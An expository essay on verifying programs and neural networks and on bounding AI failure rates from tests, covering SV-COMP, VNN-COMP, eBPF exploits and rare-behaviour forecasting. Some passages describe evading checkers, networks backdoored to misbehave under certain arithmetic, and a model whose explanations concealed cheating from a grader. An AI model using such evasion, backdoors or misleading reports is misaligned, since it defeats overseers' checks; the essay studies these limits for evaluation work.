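Developers of program verifiers can compare their tools each year in the Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP. Its 2025 edition had 2,328 termination tasks, according to Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*. Each task is a program in the language C with a known answer, and about two thirds of the programs terminate on every input. A tool gets 15 minutes of processor time per program. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, give the scoring, which has not changed since 2021:

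| Verdict | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Terminates" | +2 | −32 |
| "Does not terminate" | +1, if another tool confirms the evidence | −16 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

If a tool's "terminates" verdicts are right with probability p, each one earns 2p − 32(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 16/17, or about 94%. The break-even point for "does not terminate" verdicts is the same, provided the evidence for them is always confirmed.

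These rules penalize unsoundness but do not forbid it. A tool whose "terminates" verdicts are right 97% of the time still gains almost one point per verdict on average. In other settings the penalty could be much larger. If one wrong acceptance does as much damage as 10,000 right ones do good, a tool's acceptances must be right about 99.99% of the time to break even.

The rules also demand less evidence for "terminates". A tool that outputs "does not terminate" must supply a witness, which is a finite description of an infinite run, for a separate program to check. Beyer and Strejček explain that witnesses for termination are still being tested and do not affect the score. A tool therefore gets its two points for "terminates" if that verdict matches the known answer, whether or not it has a proof. Someone using the tool on a new program has no known answer to check the verdict against.

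### The 2026 results

The 2026 edition had 2,146 termination tasks. The organisers publish how many tasks each tool solved and its points in each subcategory, from which one can calculate how many verdicts of each kind were right:

| Tool | Score (maximum 3,734) | Terminating programs accepted, of 1,346 | Non-terminating programs rejected with a confirmed witness, of 800 | Wrong "terminates" | Wrong "does not terminate" |
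|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,368 | 1,268 | 512 | 0 | 1 |
| UAutomizer | 2,616 | 963 | 595 | 0 | 0 |
| AProVE | 2,077 | 970 | 41 | 0 | 0 |

PROTON, the top-ranked tool, accepted 94% of the terminating programs, and the other two accepted about 72%. However, at least in its earlier 2024 version, PROTON was not designed to be strictly sound. That version, described in *PROTON* (Metta, Karmarkar and colleagues, 2024), first looked for proof that the program could run forever. It added code to each loop that stored the program's state in one round and raised an alarm if the same state came back. In one of the paper's examples, a loop runs while i is below 10 and adds 1 to i unless i is 3, so it gets stuck at 3 if i starts at 3 or less. If PROTON found no such repetition, it ran a second check and reported "terminates" if the program passed. Its developers call this second check "high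 confidence, but unsound".

The search for repeated states is sound in principle, but a bug in the 2024 version made PROTON report that a terminating program ran forever. According to Li and colleagues, the version that won in 2026, PROTON 2.1, also uses a small language model to propose ranking functions. It did not accept any of the 800 non-terminating programs as terminating, which is a good record but does not prove the tool sound. The tasks are public, and before the final evaluation the organisers repeatedly run the tools on them and show the developers the results so they can fix bugs. A tool may therefore make more mistakes on programs its developers have never seen.

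A few mistakes can outweigh many correct verdicts. In the detailed results of SV-COMP (2026), an older tool, Graves-CPA, earned 1,562 points in total on the individual termination tasks. But it made at least four mistakes in a subcategory of only 34 programs, and all subcategories count equally in the final score. It ended with −994 points, below the 0 that a tool would have scored by returning "unknown" for every program.

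Rankings also depend on which programs the organisers choose. A separate group of 215 termination tasks comes from Linux device drivers, the software that lets the operating system control hardware. On these tasks, PROTON scored 37 of 257 possible points, while UAutomizer scored 201.

In the competition's largest category, tools check whether a program can ever call a particular function, which is the same kind of question as whether it ever opens the safe. This property is Pi-1, so in theory it is easier than termination. Yet the winning tool, CPAchecker, solved 8,053 of the 14,375 tasks, or 56%, whereas PROTON solved 83% of the termination tasks. These results don't contradict the theory, because it ranks problems by their hardest cases, while the share a tool solves depends on the programs in the collection.

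### Language models as analyzers

Sultan and colleagues gave the 2025 termination tasks to several language models. Each model read a program and returned a verdict, with a witness if the verdict was "does not terminate". The researchers collected 20 answers per program and scored them in two ways. In the first, they picked one answer at random. In the second, they picked ten, ignored any "unknown", and used the verdict only if the rest agreed. Otherwise they recorded "unknown".

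With the second method, GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have placed them second and third, behind PROTON and ahead of UAutomizer. Both models were released in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Abstaining when a model's answers disagreed helped the weaker models most. It raised the score of Qwen3-32B, a smaller model with public weights, from 225 to 2,895, and that of the older GPT-4o from −5,145 to 546. The drawback was more "unknown" verdicts, on 23% of programs for Qwen3-32B and 30% for GPT-4o, compared with 3% for GPT-5 and 8% for Claude. The method filters out mistakes that vary from one answer to the next, but it can't catch a mistake that a model repeats in all ten answers.

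The models were much better at reaching correct verdicts than at supporting them. Only about 41% of GPT-5's correct "does not terminate" verdicts came with a valid witness, and Claude's figure was almost the same. GPT-5's witnesses all had the right format, so the rejected ones failed because of their content. A correct verdict without a valid witness scores zero, so answering "does not terminate" would raise GPT-5's expected score only if the answer were more than about 97.5% likely to be correct. The threshold would be 94% if witnesses weren't required.

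The task is difficult partly because of the programs' length and the kind of evidence required. On 40 short programs that can run forever, Claude's first witness was valid 80% of the time. When the researchers asked instead for the exact condition on the inputs that makes the program run forever, such as "x is negative and y is 0", its first answer was right 87% of the time. On 40 other programs, whose conditions involved products and squares, its first answer was right 77% of the time.

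The models did not have to prove that a program terminates, so an operator who relied on a "terminates" verdict would be relying on the models' past accuracy. Sultan and colleagues say practical systems should pair language models with proof checkers.

### A model proposes and a verifier checks

Li and colleagues built RAINFALL, a system in which a language model proposes a ranking function and conventional software tests it. The model receives a C program with four marked gaps and fills them with code that records the ranking function's value before and after each round, and with assertions, which are statements that must hold whenever the program reaches them. The assertions express the conditions for a ranking function, for example that the new value is smaller than the old one.

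RAINFALL then makes three checks:

1. The original program must be unchanged. In one example, the model replaced "subtract y from x" with "subtract 1 from x", which made x a valid ranking function, but for a different program.
2. The assertions must cover all the conditions. In another example, the model left out the requirement that x fall in the second phase.
3. A verifier, UAutomizer, must prove that no run violates the assertions. For the loop with x and y, the model proposed −y followed by x − 2. UAutomizer found a counterexample in which both numbers were already negative while the loop was still running.

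If a check fails, RAINFALL returns the error to the model, which tries again. In the last example, the model corrected x − 2 to x and the proof succeeded. A bad proposal wastes time but does not lead to a wrong acceptance, as long as the checks are correct.

This arrangement also makes the verifier's task easier in theory. Termination on every input is a Pi-2 property, but checking a proposed ranking function only requires showing that no run violates the assertions, which is Pi-1. This is still undecidable in general, so UAutomizer may run out of time, and RAINFALL then returns "unknown" if no later attempt succeeds.

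RAINFALL, using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proved termination for 333 of 358 programs, or 93%. PROTON 2.1 solved 311, UAutomizer 283 and AProVE 282. Combining RAINFALL with PROTON's conventional methods raised the total to 346. All 358 programs have a single loop and terminate, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the tools wrongly accept programs that never terminate.

Li and colleagues also ignore integer overflow, which occurs when a number becomes too large for the space the computer has reserved for it. Their proofs therefore apply to programs whose whole numbers have no size limit. The program that runs may behave differently, as may a neural network whose verifier assumes exact arithmetic.

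### Random programs

People choose the programs used as competition tasks, often because they are difficult. Pérez-Acle's 2.2 million random programs show how often simple tests fail without this selection. He drew 200,000 programs at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, so a checker that accepted every program would have been right about 98.4% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a checker detects unsafe programs.

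Most unsafe programs opened the safe quickly, and at every program length half had done so by step 6. An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with four instructions but 30.2% of those with 24, and a 16-step test reduced the latter figure to 2.9%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample, and the slowest program opened the safe at step 123.

Longer programs can delay a violation for longer, so a test that works well at one length may fail at another. Pérez-Acle's error counts also exclude any program he could not classify with certainty. The theorems are about programs that resist classification, so the experiment provides little evidence relevant to them.

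He also measured how many safe machines a crude rule rejects. The rule accepts a machine only if it contains no instruction to open the safe. He applied it to every possible machine with three, four or five states. It never accepted an unsafe machine, but it accepted only 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. He could determine exactly which of these small machines were safe, so the wrong rejections come from the crudeness of the rule and not from undecidability.

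### The eBPF verifier

Many computers rely on the eBPF verifier, a checker in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Users can load small eBPF programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A program that read the wrong memory or never stopped could crash the whole machine, so the verifier examines each program first. According to Pérez-Acle, it admits only programs it can prove safe.

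The verifier follows the possible paths through a program and calculates the range of values each variable can have. If the program reads from a table with entries numbered 0 to 7, the verifier must prove that the entry number always lies in that range.

The verifier rejects some safe programs. Until version 5.3 of the kernel, released in 2019, it rejected every program that contained a loop, even a countdown from ten. Programmers had to write out each iteration or have a compiler do it. Since then, the verifier has accepted a loop if it can follow it to its end, but it stops after processing one million instructions. It rejects a loop that counts down from two million, even though the ranking function x proves that a countdown of any length terminates.

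The verifier has also accepted unsafe programs. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul showed that it miscalculated the ranges of some values after 32-bit operations, a flaw known as CVE-2020-8835. An ordinary user could write a program in which a value lay outside the calculated range, use it to read and change kernel memory, and take control of the machine. The developers fixed the error, but in 2021 a similar one was found in the verifier's handling of bitwise operations (CVE-2021-3490). The method of tracking ranges is sound, but the verifier is a large program, and its soundness depends on whether its developers implemented the method correctly.

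### Programs written to get past a checker

The attack on the eBPF verifier needed a program with a particular combination of operations, which a random sample of programs would be unlikely to contain. A random sample also reveals little about attacks on a test with a step limit, because anyone who knows the limit can write a program that waits until the test is over before doing what the test was meant to detect.

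SV-COMP doesn't measure resistance to this kind of attack either. Sultan and colleagues note that its tasks come from contributors in the research community and were not explicitly designed to be adversarial. They found that renaming variables and functions did not affect the models' performance, but they left adversarial rewriting of the programs to future work. An attacker might also try to mislead a language model by putting comments or confusing code in the program it analyzes.

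These figures are useful evidence of how well the tools would check an AI agent's code if the agent is only trying to complete its task, since its programs may resemble the ones in a benchmark. They are much weaker evidence if the agent, or someone who can influence its instructions, is trying to get a forbidden program past the gatekeeper that reviews the code.

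## What has been proved about trained networks

To prove a claim about a neural network, a verifier usually calculates bounds on each neuron in turn, starting from the inputs. For the one-neuron network max(0, 2x + 1), this calculation gave the exact range of outputs. In larger networks the bounds are often too wide to prove claims that are true, and much of the research on verification is about narrowing them.

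### Bounds on two neurons

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1. Suppose someone wants to certify that y is at most 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Here both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds y between 0 and 2. The claim is true, but this bound doesn't prove it, so the verifier has to return "unknown". The upper bound is too high because the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x. ReLU(x) equals 1 only at x = 1 and ReLU(−x) equals 1 only at x = −1, so they can't both equal 1 for the same input.

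Splitting the range at x = 0 fixes this. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. These two cases cover every input, which proves the claim.

The bounds also depend on how the network is written. For example, y = 2 ReLU(x) − x computes the same function, |x|, but for inputs between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds its output only between −1 and 3. A verifier can therefore prove a semantic property of one network and fail to prove it of another that computes the same function.

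A verifier can keep track of x by bounding each neuron with a straight line instead of a number. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When these are added, x cancels out and y is at most 1, so the verifier doesn't need to split. For lower bounds it can choose the slope, because ReLU(x) is at least αx for every α between 0 and 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the best bounds, and the α in its name refers to them.

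Bounds from lines can also be too loose. On the same range, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) never exceeds 0.5, but the best bound from one line per neuron is 0.75. Splitting the range at x = 0 lowers the bound to 0.5.

With exact arithmetic and unlimited time, a verifier that keeps splitting is complete, meaning it always settles the question. A ReLU neuron either outputs 0 or passes its input on unchanged. Once the verifier has fixed which of these each neuron does, the network is a linear function on the remaining region, and its largest value there is at one of the region's corners.

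Each neuron that could be in either state may double the number of cases. Ten such neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to 2<sup>300</sup>. Often far fewer occur. For example, an eight-neuron network in *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) divides its inputs into 16 regions, not 256. A verifier also only needs to split where its bounds are too loose to decide the claim, a strategy called branch and bound. But Yarbrough and colleagues, who verify the stability of control systems, note that this strategy often requires too much computation when those systems are complex.

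Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the verification problem is NP-hard, and also built an early verifier, Reluplex. It treats a network as a set of linear equations plus the ReLU conditions. It lets some of those conditions fail temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when repairs keep failing. They tried it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers each solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

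### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP compares verifiers every year on tasks that each consist of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025, eight teams took part and the main track had 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, 13 tools took part and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks. A smaller second track added six benchmarks with 245 tasks.

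α,β-CROWN won both tracks. In the main one it solved 3,164 tasks, or 94%, by proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Two people at Stony Brook University made it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code.

α,β-CROWN's results varied between benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per task | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
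|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

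For the image classifiers, the property is usually local robustness. The verifier takes one picture and tries to prove that the network's label stays the same if every pixel changes by at most a small amount. For the vision transformers, that limit was 1/255 of the full brightness range.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some of them allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, but 77 of their 200 tasks remained undecided.

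The overall share of tasks solved also depends on which tasks people submit. For several benchmarks, the proposers removed images that a simple method could already verify. Even so, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 46% of the main track's tasks by searching for a counterexample and then trying linear bounds without splitting.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. Kaulen tested the verifier α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained this way, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, and it decided 95% of 60,000 tasks. One classifier, trained to withstand pixel changes of 8/255, labelled only 57% of its test pictures correctly, and the verifier could certify the correct label for 35% of all its test pictures. Another, trained for changes of 2/255, labelled 84% correctly, and the verifier could certify 66%.

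In theory, a developer could also replace a network with a close approximation that interval analysis handles well. But Albarghouthi notes that the approximation would probably have to be exponentially large in the size of the input domain.

### The distance to language models

The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their designers simplified them further to make verification possible. A language model with 100 billion parameters would be more than a million times larger. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks, so they may return "unknown" for a property that holds.

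A language model also runs repeatedly, with each output becoming part of the next input, so any looseness in the bounds can grow from one pass to the next. Networks that control vehicles or robots pose a similar problem, because each action changes what the network observes next. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write that the best tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and physical dynamics of real autonomous systems.

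The benchmark closest to chatbots is safeNLP. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons decides, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The benchmark uses variations of a sentence, including misspellings and paraphrases, and takes the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. The verifier must then prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

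α,β-CROWN proved this for 39% of the boxes and refuted it for the rest. These proofs cover only the small classifier, because nobody verified the language model that produces the numbers. A new paraphrase might fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Conversely, a counterexample might be a list of numbers that no sentence produces.

### Wrong verdicts

In VNN-COMP, a tool gains 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for a wrong one, so it breaks even if about 94% of its verdicts are correct. The threshold is almost the same in the competition for program analyzers.

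For most tasks, the organisers don't know the right answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. A verdict of "proved" counts as correct unless another tool refutes it.

The tool SobolBox benefited from this rule. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports "proved" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound. On 21 tasks about networks that generate images, SobolBox got credit for nine proofs, one more than α,β-CROWN. It also got two penalties, which took away more points than it earned on the other 19 tasks.

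There is a similar doubt about the results for vision transformers. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold and received full marks. α,β-CROWN could prove only 123, and no tool found a counterexample to the other 77. But the benchmark's proposers had already removed most pictures for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its verdicts alone are weak evidence.

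Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty. α,β-CROWN had one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Agate had 955, after a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. Tools were penalised for missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so these figures don't show how many proofs were false.

Some benchmarks are designed to catch false proofs. Verifiers often start with a quick search for counterexamples, which can hide errors in the part that constructs proofs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) uses networks trained to be wrong on a few chosen inputs and right on most others, so that this search rarely finds the mistakes. Its 26 networks contain 206 hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's only penalty in 2026 came on a version of this benchmark, which its own team had proposed. Another benchmark turns logical formulas with known answers into networks, and four tools solved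 all 100 of its tasks.

A more general remedy is to require each verifier to output a certificate, meaning a proof that a separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues give this as a long-term goal. For now, anyone who relies on a "proved" verdict has to trust the verifier's code.

### When the computer rounds

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network as it runs on a computer. *No Soundness in the Real World* demonstrates this with simple sums. Single-precision arithmetic, which uses 32 bits per number, rounds 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 to 2<sup>24</sup>, so 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> comes out as 0. In double precision, which uses 64 bits, the result is 1. The output of a neuron that computes this sum can therefore show which precision the computer is using.

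The researchers added such a neuron to a network that recognises handwritten digits and used it to switch the network to wrong answers. One version labelled 98.11% of the test digits correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision.

The order of additions can have the same effect. In double precision, evaluated from left to right, 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>53</sup> gives 0, but 2<sup>53</sup> − 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 gives 1. The order depends on the hardware, the software and how many inputs the computer processes together. On one graphics processor, another of their networks was right 0.11% of the time when it received one picture at a time, and 98.11% when it received ten.

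One study tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten caught the network whose behaviour depended on the number of pictures, because the verifiers' bounds happened to cover both results. But all ten missed a network whose behaviour depended on precision and another that misbehaves only under a few rare orders of addition. None of the environments tested triggered this last misbehaviour, but a verifier that covers every possible order should still have caught it.

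An attacker has to design these networks deliberately. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter mainly when an output is very close to its limit. VNN-COMP has a rule for such cases. If a supposed counterexample misses the required output by no more than 0.0001 when the organisers run it, the tool that found it keeps its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that proved the property.

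Bound propagation can cover the deployed network if the computer always adds in the same known order and the verifier exactly matches that order and the computer's precision and rounding. The certificate would then apply only to that setup, so a change to the hardware or the number of inputs processed together would require verifying the network again.

### Proofs from an understanding of the mechanism

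Most verifiers use only a network's structure and weights, without an account of what it has learned to do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an account makes proofs shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The trained models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and they copy to the output whichever number gets the most attention.

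There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so it is feasible to run a model on all of them. This gives its exact accuracy but requires about 2<sup>47</sup> arithmetic operations. The researchers then used their understanding of the mechanism to prove lower bounds on accuracy with less work:

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.9% |
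| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Check fewer combinations and assume the worst about the rest | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2<sup>21</sup> | 34.9% |

The 95.3% bound relies on a theorem that if a transformer of this type is right about certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right about a related input with four. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the bound by 25 more points.

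The shorter proofs lose so much because they replace parts of the model with approximations. The leftover errors are small, but unless the researchers know how the errors combine, they have to assume the worst case. When they approximated three matrices separately, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the proof established almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, the problem would be worse in deeper networks.

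A bound on average accuracy is also much weaker than a guarantee that a behaviour never occurs. A model with the average accuracy here, 99.92%, is still wrong on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations of networks. An accurate and simple explanation should lead to a tight bound and a short proof. The bound doesn't have to be good enough for a safety guarantee to be useful for grading. The paper also cites later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

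### Writing the property down

It was easy to state exactly what those transformers should do, because the largest of four numbers is simple to compute. There is no exact definition of what counts as recognising a cat, and Bollig remarks that if we could write one, we probably wouldn't need a network.

Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from a picture that already has a label. It has an exact formula, but it covers only a small range of pixel changes to that picture. If the picture shows a cat, a new photograph of the same cat from another angle will almost certainly be outside that range. If the network labels the original picture wrongly, the proof shows only that it makes the same mistake on every picture in that range.

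Another way to avoid defining a property is to use a second network to evaluate it. One VNN-COMP benchmark contains networks that generate pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance. There is no formula for the vehicle's distance in a picture, so the benchmark includes another network that estimates it. The verifier must prove that the estimate is close to the requested distance. If the estimate is wrong for some picture, the proof can be correct even though the vehicle appears at the wrong distance.

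Developers of language models would face the same difficulty. They could precisely define "never outputs this exact command", but there is no agreed formula for "never gives a harmful answer". The same instructions for handling a poison might protect one reader and help another to hurt someone. A developer could train a classifier to score answers for harm and try to prove that the model's answers always score below a limit. But even if that proof succeeded, it would not rule out harmful answers that the classifier scored too low.

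## What testing a model can establish

Developers cannot yet prove how networks the size of a large language model will behave, so they mostly rely on tests. They run the model on a sample of inputs and count the failures. A model that passes every test may still fail on other inputs, but the number of tests sets a likely upper limit on its failure rate.

### No failures in n tests

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and a tester picks n uses at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record would be. By convention, statisticians exclude a value of p if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

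(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the borderline value of p is about 3/n.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.03%. A model that fails at this rate would pass all 10,000 tests about one time in 20, so the tests don't rule out that rate. In a billion uses, it would fail about 300,000 times. Lowering the limit to one failure per billion uses would take three billion tests without a failure.

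The 5% convention is why people call 3/n a limit "at 95% confidence". The phrase means that a model whose failure rate is above the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean that the model has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the tester knew beforehand. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. If the model fails one of the n tests, the limit at 95% confidence rises to about 4.7/n.

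OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model, before its release, redid the last step of 54,218 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. An automated monitor rated the model's actions for severity from 0 to 4, where 4 means that an action seems to belong to a broader misaligned plan. It rated no actions at 4, which gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 55 such actions per million tasks. It rated 34 tasks, or about 630 per million, at severity 3, which covers actions such as deleting cloud data without the user's approval.

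### What the calculation assumes

The limit of 3/n applies to real use only if the tests are a random sample of it. Handwritten test sets rarely are, and even a good sample goes out of date when users find new things to do with a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that, during limited internal use, a model for long-running tasks had failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. Attackers also break the assumption because they don't choose inputs at random, and once they find one that makes the model fail, they can send it repeatedly.

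The tests must also be independent. Suppose the 10,000 tests cover 100 scenarios, each worded 100 ways. If the result depends only on the scenario, the tester has in effect run 100 tests, and the limit is 3%. Retesting after a failed round causes a different problem. If a developer makes a small change after each failed round and tests again with 10,000 fresh inputs, a model whose failure rate stays at 0.03% has a 5% chance of passing each round. Over 14 rounds, it has a better than even chance of passing at least once, and the developer might then report only the round it passed.

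Finally, someone or something has to notice the failures. If a grader flags only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. If it never flags a certain kind of failure, a clean record gives no limit for that kind. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes nearly overlooking failures while testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An automated grader had marked some of the model's solutions as cheating, but peralice at first blamed bugs in the grader because the model's explanations looked honest. The numbers in the explanations differed from those in the code, in ways that changed what the solutions did.

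### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test that a model passes can still show how close it came to failing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question might get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability of the harmful answer the question's elicitation probability. They measure it for every question in a small test set and use the highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set.

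Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume, from extreme value theory, that −log Q(n) shrinks as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n divides it by the same factor. For example, suppose Q(100) is 10<sup>−8</sup> and Q(1,000) is 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10<sup>−2</sup> for Q(10,000) and 10<sup>−1</sup> for Q(100,000). A tester who asked 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly see no failures, but among 100,000 questions, one would probably get a harmful answer about one time in ten.

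They tested this on questions designed to get instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the numbers of questions and models they tried, 72% were. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the questions rather than only the riskiest few.

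Most of these forecasts used the probabilities the model assigns to one particular harmful answer, which requires grey-box access. An evaluator who sees only the text must ask each question many times. In a smaller experiment that did this, with at least 100 answers per question, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one question would get a harmful answer more often than not.

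The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the test set, while popular models receive billions. Jones and colleagues also assume that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model.

Other researchers have tried to make the test questions more like real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut them off after one of the user's messages, have the new model write the next reply, and count the replies that contain misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the rates after release. They could compare this method with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in 13 cases where the real rate had changed by at least half.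 Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

The sizes of the forecasts were less reliable. The worst forecast, for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate measured later was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they did better for the rates that changed most.

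They also aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only at rates of at least about 0.003%, or 30,000 cases in a billion replies. By the 3/n formula, ruling out that rate takes 100,000 tests with no misbehaviour. Outside evaluators usually can't run such tests on real traffic because, as OpenAI notes, laboratories can't normally share private conversations. Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of chats gave weaker but still useful forecasts.

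### One bad input in 2<sup>128</sup>

All of these methods depend on failures leaving some trace in the sample, and a failure on a single input may leave none. Suppose a system takes a 128-bit input, opens the safe on exactly one of the 2<sup>128</sup> (about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>) possible inputs, and does nothing on the others. Each unsuccessful test rules out only the input tested, so the results can't help the tester choose the next one. If every input is equally likely to be the one that opens the safe, q different tests find it with probability q/2<sup>128</sup>. A tester who had run a billion billion tests per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 0.13% of the inputs.

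A tester with only black-box access must try every input to certify that no bad input exists, because any untested input could be bad.

The 3/n limit is still correct for this system. Its failure rate is about 3 × 10<sup>−39</sup>, so someone who picks inputs at random will almost certainly never see it fail. But the limit offers no protection against someone who knows the bad input. The method of Jones and colleagues doesn't help either, because every other input has an elicitation probability of exactly zero, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from.

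Trained models often provide more information to guide a search for failures. Jones and colleagues found that many questions have a small but nonzero probability of eliciting the behaviour being tested for, and a red team can start from the most promising questions and vary them. However, Jones and colleagues warn that such a search can get stuck or look for the wrong kind of input, and may also find failures too rare to matter in practice.

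### Does reading the weights help?

Reading a system's internals can sometimes settle a question that no number of tests could. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no fast checker can be both sound and complete, and gives a small example. A system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a stored threshold. The system is acceptable if the threshold is at most 0.05. Two systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same output on every input outside that range. Any fixed set of n inputs leaves a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide, and all thresholds inside the gap give the same test results. But anyone who can read the stored threshold can tell immediately whether the system is acceptable. Agarwal's proof leaves out this possibility because it counts only what a checker learns from queries.

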